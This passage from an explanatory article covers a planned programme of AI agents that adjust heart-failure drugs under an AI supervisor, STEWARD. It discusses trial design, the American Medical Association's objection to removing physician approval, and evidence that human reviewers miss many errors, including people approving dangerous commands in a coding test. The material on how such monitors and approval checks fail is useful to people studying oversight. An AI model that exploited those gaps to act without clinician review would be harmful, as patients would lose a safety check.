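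The randomised trials will compare patients who have an agent with patients who receive usual care. They will measure hospital admissions, emergency visits, deaths from cardiovascular disease, serious adverse events and costs. They are due to start two years into the programme and last up to 15 months. The treatment teams must apply to the FDA within those first two years, so their applications will have to rely on earlier, smaller studies. Atman, for example, plans a shadow-mode study at a single centre before it applies.

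The trials can show whether an agent and its supervisor together do better than usual care. They are less suited to isolating the supervisor's contribution, because ARPA-H's plan does not include a group whose agent has no supervisor or a group in which clinicians approve each change. Patients might do well simply because the treatment agent made few mistakes. However, ARPA-H plans to assess STEWARD's monitoring separately during the trials, and STEWARD's records could show which errors it caught.

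### The dispute over clinician approval

The American Medical Association supports efforts to widen access to heart care but objects to removing the doctor. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that autonomous AI care "without clear physician oversight raises serious concerns about patient safety", as Fierce Healthcare reported when the programme began. He added that mistakes in heart care can be life-threatening.

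Warraich answers that the agent will extend the clinical team and call on it when needed. Under the plan, a doctor decides whether to prescribe the agent, the supervisor sends doubtful cases to clinicians, and each health system has to set limits that require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations. But how much clinicians are involved depends largely on where health systems set those limits. If every increase in a heart-failure drug counted as high risk, clinicians would have to approve each one, much as they do now, but if few did, the supervisor would be the only check on most dose changes.

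The Stanford team describes its own role more cautiously than ARPA-H does. Ashley told Vuong that the researchers do not plan for STEWARD to automate the medical process, and that it is meant to assist doctors by giving them more time for specialised decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the call for proposals, because a supervisor that lets dose changes proceed without a doctor's approval helps automate treatment, even if it prescribes nothing itself.

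Whyte's concern also depends on a doctor's approval being a strong safeguard, and the evidence for this is mixed. In Anthropic's coding test, people approved most of the dangerous commands. Doctors who reviewed AI-drafted discharge documents caught most of the unsupported statements but few of the wrong abbreviations. A cardiologist who knows the patient may do better than either group, especially with the first few requests of the day.

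The Johns Hopkins evaluators could test this by giving the same proposed dose changes, some of them wrong, to STEWARD and to clinicians who review them at a realistic pace. The comparison would also show whether the two miss different errors, in which case a health system might want both for its riskiest patients. In a county without a cardiologist, patients without the agent may have only a family doctor with little time, or nobody to adjust their drugs. A supervisor that misses more errors than a cardiologist could still leave those patients better off.
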